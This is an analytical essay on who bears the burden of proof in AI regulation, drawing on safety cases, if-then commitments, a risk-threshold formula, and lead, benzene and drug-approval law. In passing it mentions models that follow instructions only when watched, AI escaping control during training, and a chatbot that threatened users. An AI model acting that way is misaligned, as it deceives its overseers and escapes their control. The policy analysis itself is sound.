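By 2023 some testers treated an AI model as safe unless they found something wrong with it. That put the burden of proof on a small team with limited time, and a developer could benefit from a short or shallow test. Critics wanted to require developers to show that their models were safe.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) turned this into a more detailed proposal. Regulators would list the kinds of catastrophe that worried them and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their activities kept each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock.

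A developer could support its case with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. Behaviour alone may mislead, because a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. The paper therefore suggests testing the developer's tools on pairs of models that give identical answers. One model in each pair has learned to follow instructions, while the other has learned to follow them only when somebody seems to be watching. If the developer cannot tell them apart, it has little reason to trust its tools on the model it wants to sell. The paper concedes that, as of 2024, research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen such a case. Under the paper's proposal, the case could also include evidence about the company, such as its security and emergency plans.

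The main objection to requiring developers to prove a model safe is that nobody knows how to do it, so the rule would amount to a ban. Requiring proof makes sense when engineers know that some designs are safe and the manufacturer only has to show that it used one. AI developers know of no such designs. A strict rule might also hold back a careful developer while a careless one elsewhere went ahead.

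A rule could require developers to supply evidence of safety, which is less than proof. A company might report that skilled people spent months trying to make the model do something dangerous and failed. This is reasonable to ask for, but a company that barely looked would also find nothing, so the rule would have to specify how hard the developer must look and who decides whether it looked hard enough.

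Another reply is that developers would only have to meet a stated limit, not prove perfect safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, asks for nuclear power station designs whose expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. But nuclear engineers can calculate such a figure from what they know about pumps, valves and other parts, and AI developers have nothing comparable for a model. Testing alone cannot realistically show that the odds of a catastrophe are as low as 1 in 100,000. If a regulator insisted on solid evidence for that number, the limit would amount to a ban, and if it accepted experts' guesses, the number would look much more precise than the knowledge behind it.

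A limit also needs a unit. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, and ten developers each release five models a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or roughly 1% over two decades.

British safety regulation offers an alternative to setting a numerical limit on risk. It requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions once their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. A developer could meet this requirement today by showing which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. However, the remaining risk could still be very large if nobody knows how to reduce it.

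Staged permission seems the best of the replies. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed a version for an imagined project in which the US government develops the most powerful AI itself. The project would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage of development. Staff would have to report warning signs well before a model became dangerous enough to require a pause, so managers had time to act.

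The same approach could work for a private company. A regulator might first allow use inside the company, then by a thousand vetted customers, and then by the public. A developer that failed to make its case would stay at its current stage, which is much less drastic than losing the model. Each stage would also produce evidence for the next. This would ease the problem David Edsall saw in 1925, when the only way to measure the harm from leaded petrol was to let people use it.

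Staged permission helps only if the check comes before the stage at which the harm could happen. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that thieves could steal a model a company uses only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete. A check before public release would be too late to prevent either.

### What a safety case contains

Most of these proposals end with the developer handing over a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide one into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument usually depends on assumptions as well, and writing them down separately makes them easier to challenge. A very short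 case for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its filters on, the model gives amateurs no substantial help in making a virus beyond what the internet offers. |
| Argument | Amateurs would need detailed help with several laboratory steps, and the filters block such help. |
| Evidence | Forty specialists spent two weeks trying to get past the filters. Two succeeded, and the developer has closed both gaps. |
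| Assumptions | Attackers are no more skilful than the specialists. Closing the two gaps opened no others. Later updates will not weaken the filters. Nobody will steal the model and run it without them. |

The claim could be false even if all the evidence in this case is accurate. If someone stole the model and removed the filters, the specialists' two weeks of work would show nothing about what the thief could do. A critic can also see exactly which part of the case to challenge, which is hard with a general assurance that the model has passed extensive testing.

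Small doubts about each assumption also add up. If each of the four assumptions is 95% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 81%. A regulator who wanted to be 95% sure could not reach that level from this argument, even though each assumption meets it on its own.

British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name but little of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of use. Frontier AI researchers mostly write about a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is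 safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the case.

This criticism seems right. If a safety case contains only the developer's statement that it looked for danger and found none, the developer formally has the burden of proof but has to show very little, and the model is again presumed safe until somebody finds a problem.

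Feakins and colleagues also found a template for AI safety cases that attached evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument linking the two. Engineers call the result of such habits "paper safety", meaning documents that confirm what the company had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has complained that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence.

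Another problem is that the top claim can leave out some harms. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, which it defines as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A model that flattered its users and reinforced their mistakes could pass, however many people it affected, because no single event would be large enough to count.

Their objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But having someone argue the other side still seems useful when the developer writes the safety case and knows far more than the regulator.

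Lee and colleagues doubt that the older methods are enough on their own. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice and that its safety case is out of date. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the case continually with new test results. Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic about the older methods, but they too would keep the case open to revision while the model is in use.

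### The quarrel over evidence-based AI policy

A safety case requires evidence, and there is still little evidence about many AI risks. The debate over what governments should do in the meantime has become a dispute about "evidence-based AI policy". It began in earnest with SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

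In a statement published during that debate, Bommasani and colleagues argued that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because laws based on a misunderstanding of a risk may do more harm than good. They defined neither phrase. They also called for more research, better monitoring and more transparency, and for a plan that would match possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to suitable policies.

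Casper and colleagues replied that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could learn little from the incident. Companies may avoid recording dangers because lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's worried email could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth.

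Their solution treats two kinds of rule differently. A "substantive" rule limits what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. A "process" rule governs how the developer goes about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they examined in February 2025, the European Union had adopted the most of these measures. None of the seven had given courts the power to compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'.

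Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of some process rules. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent risk assessment needs scarce experts and access to company secrets. They answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is a good argument for applying the rules to those developers, but a weaker one for applying them to everyone else. They also complain that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

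The two sides disagree less than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence only for highly committal rules, and Casper and colleagues mostly proposed rules that would produce evidence. By July 2025 many of the seventeen were themselves urging policymakers to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. Both groups now favour giving developers a burden of production, and they disagree mainly about who should then have to persuade whom.

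A rule that only sets out a process does not settle what happens while the evidence is incomplete. The committee that studied leaded petrol in 1926 wanted the government to keep collecting evidence, and sales resumed anyway. Similarly, an AI developer could file every required report and keep selling a dangerous model unless someone had decided beforehand which findings would stop sales.

### Agreeing the response in advance

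An "if-then commitment" is an attempt to make that decision early by requiring certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recommended such commitments as an answer to the dispute, because people who disagree about whether a capability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. If legislators waited for the capability to appear and then took two years to pass a law, they might well be too late. Transformer argued that governments should make companies adopt and keep such commitments, but that it was too early to write the details into law.

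Frontier AI companies already have voluntary policies of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that these policies differ in their thresholds, how often the companies test, and what happens when a model is too dangerous. Some provide for deleting the model, and others only for pausing its development.

An if-then commitment still contains a burden of proof, because someone has to decide whether the model has the capability. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Unfinished or inconclusive tests therefore led to more protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards for this reason, although it had ruled out the need for an even higher level.

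The safeguards included filters that monitored users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing a file as large as the model would take a long time. The company warned that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it could remove or adjust the protections if it later found them unnecessary.

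These burdens were small compared with withholding the model, which probably made the doubt easier to admit. If the policy had required Anthropic to cancel the release, its staff would have faced much more pressure to conclude that the model was safe. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the consequence. Its policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework", changed three times between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

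One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal pace, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position on this threshold changed. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

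On that evidence, the outcome in July would have depended on how the claim was worded. Anthropic would have crossed a threshold that applied unless it could rule out a doubling, but not one that applied only once somebody had shown a doubling.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that on 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment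 is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Letting expectations count makes sense because a threshold that required observed evidence would tend to apply too late. By the time a test shows that models are improving faster, the research behind the improvement is already over. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

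Forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than test results. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment covered forecasts for future models. A company's admission of risk is more believable than a reassurance because it does not obviously help the company, although a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks generously.

Meeting the threshold leads mainly to closer monitoring. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. In its policy, it also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't name any future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration, so nobody outside the company can tell what would count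 as evidence against it.

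## Setting the strength of proof by the cost of each mistake

After deciding what somebody must show, the drafter of a rule has to choose how strong the evidence must be. A regulator that is unsure whether an AI model is dangerous can restrict a harmless model (a false alarm) or permit a dangerous one (a missed harm). If a missed harm would be far worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to restrict the model on weaker evidence of danger, and a short formula gives the threshold.

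### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause the harm, *B* the loss from a false alarm (mostly benefits that people go without) and *H* the loss from a missed harm. A regulator that restricts the model loses *B* if the model was harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. A regulator that permits the model loses *H* if the model is harmful, so its expected loss is *p* × *H*. Restricting is the better bet when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

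*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard that courts use in disputes over money. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his statement makes a wrongful conviction at least ten times as bad, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%. A 95% standard implies that one mistake is 19 times as bad as the other.

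With a threshold like this, it matters less who has the burden of proof. Making a critic show at least a 1% chance of harm is nearly the same as making a developer show at least a 99% chance of no harm. The burden still decides the outcome when nobody can estimate *p*, which is common with AI.

### A trillion-dollar harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost $10 billion in lost benefits if it was harmless, and that releasing it would cost $1 trillion if it was harmful. Delay has the lower expected cost when the probability of harm is above 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. A regulator that had to show harm was more likely than not would have to allow the release even at a 40% risk, accepting an expected loss of $400 billion to avoid one of $6 billion.

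| Restriction | Loss from a false alarm | Loss from a missed harm | Restrict if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | $100 million | $1 trillion | 0.01% |
| Delay | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Delay | $10 billion | $100 billion | 9% |
| Delay | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| Permanent ban | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 17% |
| Permanent ban | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 50% |

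The right standard of proof for regulating AI depends on the restriction as well as the danger. For example, evidence that is far too weak to justify a ban may be ample to justify a filter.

Evidence about AI usually concerns what a model can do, whereas *p* is the probability of actual harm. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the chance that AI at least doubled their success was about 7%. If such a doubling had a one in 100 chance of leading to a trillion-dollar epidemic, *p* would be 0.07%. That would justify safeguards costing $100 million, if they worked reasonably well, but not a delay costing $10 billion. The one in 100 figure is a guess, and *p* depends on it as much as on the trial result.

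The formula also assumes that the restriction prevents the harm. If there is a 90% chance that another company will release an equally dangerous model anyway, a delay prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. But losing $1 trillion all at once may well be more than 100 times as bad as losing $10 billion, which would lower the threshold.

A developer that does the same calculation with only its own gains and losses will get a different threshold. If it stands to gain $10 billion from a release and can lose at most the $50 billion it is worth, its threshold is about 17%. A company could therefore estimate the risk honestly and still release a model whose risk is many times what society should accept.

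### Pauses, bans and the value of waiting

A regulator can lift a pause, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped to found the economic theory of irreversible choices. Its idea, which economists call quasi-option value, is that delaying an irreversible decision can be worth giving up some immediate benefit if you will know more later.

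The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the owner waits, clearing the forest later is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting lets the owner take the better option in each case, whereas clearing the forest today can't be undone. The case for clearing it today therefore has to be stronger than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require.

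Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion harm. Releasing it means an expected loss of $50 billion. A permanent ban costing $200 billion would be justified only if the chance of harm were at least 17%, so a ban is not justified here. A one-year pause costs $10 billion. If the year's research reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, the regulator can then make the right decision, having lost $10 billion instead of an expected $50 billion.

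Imperfect research can still justify the pause. If it would detect a real danger only half the time and never raised a false alarm, the expected loss from pausing would be $35 billion, still less than the expected loss from releasing the model now. The pause breaks even when the research has a one in five chance of detecting the danger. But if nobody learns anything, the regulator faces the same 5% risk a year later and has wasted $10 billion.

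*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem for a pause that leaves time for safety research. In Gan's model, a regulator promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1% a month and, so that a rival cannot overtake, to delay development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, the most advanced AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, which would take at least 17 months to gain even if the company used all its computing power for safety research.

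No policy could keep both promises if safety research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumed. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and Gan's numbers come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The numbers are useful mainly for showing that an advocate of a pause has to argue both that the danger is large and that somebody has a good use for the time.

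Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects as they use more of it. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator, may care too little about harm to others, and cannot undo an expansion. They prove that a regulator worried about the worst case does best with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which changes as evidence arrives. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does no damage, because it keeps open the option of stopping.

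This is a good theoretical argument for letting developers release a model in stages. The theorem shows what kind of rule to write, but the regulator has to work out how strict to make the cap from its own beliefs about the danger.

Expecting to know more later can also be a reason to take fewer precautions now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compared two societies that face the same risk from a possibly toxic product, but only one expects to learn from science how toxic it is. That society can use more of the product today, since it can cut back if the findings are bad. But because it plans to wait for the findings before adjusting, it also faces more risk later, which a prudent society would prepare for by using less today.

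The cautious effect outweighs the opposing one only if "prudence", a measure of how much people set aside against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In the most common economic model of risk aversion, this holds only if people are less risk-averse than many studies suggest. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the argument from irreversibility has a weak economic basis because of such competing effects.

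Their objection applies more to some AI harms than to others. The toxic product does more damage as exposure builds up, much as years of relying on a chatbot might weaken somebody's skills, and a society can cut back on either partway through. Publishing a dangerous model is more like clearing the forest, because a single decision takes away the chance to decide again later. The case for a pause is therefore strongest just before an irreversible step.

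### Britain's Red Flag Acts

A pause does little harm only if somebody lifts it. In 1865 the best known of Britain's Red Flag Acts limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The Act dealt with a real problem, since steam traction engines weighed up to 14 tons, frightened horses and had already killed people. Railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade, which stood to lose business, also wanted strict limits.

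By the 1890s engineers were building cars that weighed about a ton, but the law still treated them as traction engines. Parliament waited until 1896 to free light vehicles from the walking escort and raise their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. In 1865 a false alarm had done little harm, because few people wanted to travel by traction engine. That harm grew as vehicles improved, while better brakes and steering reduced the danger, but Parliament took three decades to relax the rules.

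It is hard to say how much Britain lost. Petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the Acts held them back for about ten years rather than thirty, though critics blame the Acts for letting France, Germany and the United States take the lead in making cars. The danger was real, since a car killed a pedestrian in London in August 1896, the same month in which Parliament relaxed the law. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if the risk did not exist, so they would probably have left the Acts out. The Acts were a costly false alarm in a looser sense, because much lighter rules would have dealt with most of the danger.

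A regulator should therefore account for the chance that a temporary restriction will outlive its purpose. If a one-year pause costing $10 billion has a one in ten chance of lasting ten years, its expected cost is $19 billion, and the threshold for a $1 trillion harm nearly doubles, to 1.9%. An expiry date helps because the pause then ends unless the regulator makes a fresh case for it, whereas the carmakers of the 1890s had to persuade Parliament to act.

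### Two courts on "significant risk"

American courts have used reasoning very similar to the formula, but have disagreed about what should happen when nobody can measure the risk.

The Clean Air Act let the US Environmental Protection Agency restrict a fuel additive that "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency decided that lead from car exhausts posed "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years. Ethyl and other companies sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm. A panel of three D.C. Circuit judges set the rules aside by two votes to one. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

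Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger means a threat of harm, so a hurricane can endanger a town that it misses. Ethyl had also argued that the harm must at least be "probable". Wright rejected this because danger depends on severity as well as probability. The risk that justifies regulation, he wrote, is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". When a missed harm would be far worse than a false alarm, the formula gives almost the same result, because doubling *H* roughly halves the threshold. Wright also took some account of *B*, noting that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction instead of an immediate stop.

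He explained that researchers could not get proof because nobody had yet lived a whole life with so much lead in the air, there were no unexposed people to use for comparison, and it would be wrong to poison volunteers. Kehoe's failure to find anybody without lead, which had once helped to keep the fuel on sale, was now a reason not to wait for proof.

Ethyl also argued that, to be regulated, lead from petrol had to be dangerous "in and of itself", apart from the lead in food and paint. Wright answered with an example in which people got 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount alone would threaten their health, but the total of 60 would. If each source had to be dangerous by itself, no agency could regulate either. An AI rule that considers only the risk each new model adds has the same weakness.

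Wright allowed the agency to rely on suspected links and incomplete data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

Four years later the Supreme Court took a stricter view in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, presumed that a substance known to cause cancer had no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise. So it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence about the risk at 10.

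The Court struck down the new limit, again by five votes to four. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, and it had not tried to. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant.

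The costs help explain the decision. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly $200 million in the first year, then $34 million a year. An industry witness estimated that the old limit caused at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. On that estimate, the new limit would have cost around $300 million for each life it saved in its first six years. The estimate of deaths came from the side that wanted the rule struck down, but OSHA had not offered its own.

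Only three of the nine justices joined the passage that gave OSHA the burden of proof, but the requirement to find a significant risk remained. The Justice Department described a later case about dust in cottonseed oil mills, in which all the medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to collect better evidence. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

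The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Stevens required proof of a significant risk, but not proof that anybody would die, and he allowed agencies to use cautious assumptions. An AI rule could likewise require a regulator to show that a model more likely than not carries at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is far easier than showing that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

The decisions lead to different results when nobody can tell whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Wright would let the agency use its judgment, while Stevens would rule against it. This kind of uncertainty will probably be the norm for frontier AI. Each judge was interpreting a particular statute, and Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that a substance was safe. A legislature can write its preference into the law so that courts don't have to guess.

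### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many treaties and national laws deal with missing evidence through the precautionary principle. The best-known version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, governments should not delay cost-effective protection merely because the science is uncertain when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

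This rules out one bad excuse for doing nothing, but it does not set a standard of proof or put the burden on anyone. Gollier and colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content", although they think its message to politicians is clear. One stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

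The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong ones forbid every course of action. Banning genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage, but it might also leave people hungry. Slow drug approval protects some patients, but others die waiting for treatment. If a possible harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids the crops, the ban on the crops and doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often the unfamiliar ones.

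His argument applies well to AI. Withholding a model could delay a medical treatment or help a less careful developer take the lead. Special interests can also exploit a vague principle. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that people may use it for demagogy or protectionism. The railway companies of 1865, for example, could have used it to protect their business.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by narrowing the principle. He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only under certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must also be ones that could realistically lead to unacceptable outcomes.

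The condition about gains is the hardest to apply to AI. Someone who expects slightly better office software from AI can easily accept it, but someone who expects cures for major diseases cannot. Gardiner's version therefore helps little when people disagree about how much good AI will do.

Daniel Steel's answer, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), is easier to use in a rule. Anyone who invokes the principle has to say how bad a harm must be, and how much evidence of it is enough, to justify a precaution. The same test then applies to the precaution, which is rejected if there is that much evidence that it would cause harm that bad. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the least costly.

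Suppose a model should be banned whenever experts can describe a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. They can probably also describe how the ban might cause one, for instance by giving the lead to a developer with no safeguards, so the ban fails Steel's test. Filters and protection against theft would probably pass, because it is hard to see how they could cause a catastrophe. The test does not need numbers, but like the formula it makes people consider the damage a precaution might do.

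### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The formula needs a value for *p*, and for the worst AI risks there may be no good way to get one. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) review the possible sources in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles human extinction from AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI, so estimates of its risk have to rest on personal judgment.

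Track records can't show whose judgment to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. She could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet a common scoring method would need around 100 million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

Judgments of the risk also differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. These estimates are also old, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2022.

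Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, because a state should not limit freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who have to justify their estimates, and this makes release the default. But they also assert that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they leave the argument for that to a later essay. A reader pointed out below the essay that this claim is uncertain too. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

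Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against forecasts of extinction. It is weaker against estimates of whether a model can break into a network, because people can test that. They themselves see a use for forecasts of what AI will be able to do. If-then commitments can rely on such test results, so officials can apply them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Whoever writes a commitment still has to judge which results are worrying enough to trigger it.

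Officials can also use the formula backwards, by asking how likely a harm would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose that serious estimates of the chance of a $1 trillion harm from a model ranged from 0.25% to 12%, as the AI experts' estimates did. A precaution costing less than about $2.5 billion would be worthwhile at every estimate in that range, and one costing more than about $136 billion would not be worthwhile at any. People who disagreed about the risk by a factor of nearly 50 could still agree to require $100 million of safeguards and to reject a $200 billion ban. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. As their reader replied, the policies should also help if the risk is high.

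The $10 billion cost of the pause falls between the two figures. The pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, but some estimates are above that and others are below it. So the developer can release the model if the regulator has to show that the risk is above 1%, but has to delay the release if the burden is on the developer to show that the risk is below 1%.

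## Evidence before sale: how drug approval places the burden

American drug law first put the burden of proof on the government and later moved it to companies. Until 1938 the government had to prove that a medicine was adulterated or mislabelled before taking it off the market. Since 1962 a company has had to show that a new drug is safe and that it works, and can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want the 1962 arrangement.

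### When the government had to prove fraud

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false and misleading labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban covered false statements about what was in a drug but not false promises to cure, so the government lost its case over Dr. Johnson's cancer treatment. Congress then banned false promises too, but only if the seller intended to defraud the buyer.

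*FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the agency's historian, Junod, describes how hard it was to prove that a drug's maker meant to cheat buyers. In the mid-1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a supposed cure for diabetes that contained milk sugar and horsetail, a plant. Some diabetics were taking it instead of insulin. The maker produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing the writers had died of diabetes. The maker still won because the court found that he had not meant to cheat anyone, and Banbar stayed on sale.

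In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of this "Elixir Sulfanilamide", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that opens with the case. Nobody had checked whether it was toxic. It killed more than 100 people (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they didn't.

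### Two changes of default

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 put the burden of proof on drug companies. Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety from "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". But the company could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a deadline the FDA could extend to 180. A weak application could therefore succeed because the FDA was busy.

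The company did not generally have to show that the drug worked. Even the safety evidence was often poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies gave doctors samples and submitted their replies, such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, thought the company had too little evidence about long-term use. She kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given thalidomide to nearly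 20,000 patients as an experimental drug.

The 1938 Act had kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because one official persisted. In October 1962, Congress amended the Act to require evidence that a drug works and consent from most trial participants. The amendments also replaced automatic approval with what a federal court, in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals v. Richardson*, called "a positive act of approval".

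| Period | Who has to show what | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1938 | Government shows that the drug is adulterated or mislabelled | The drug is sold |
| 1938 to 1962 | Company shows that the drug is safe | The drug is sold after 60 days |
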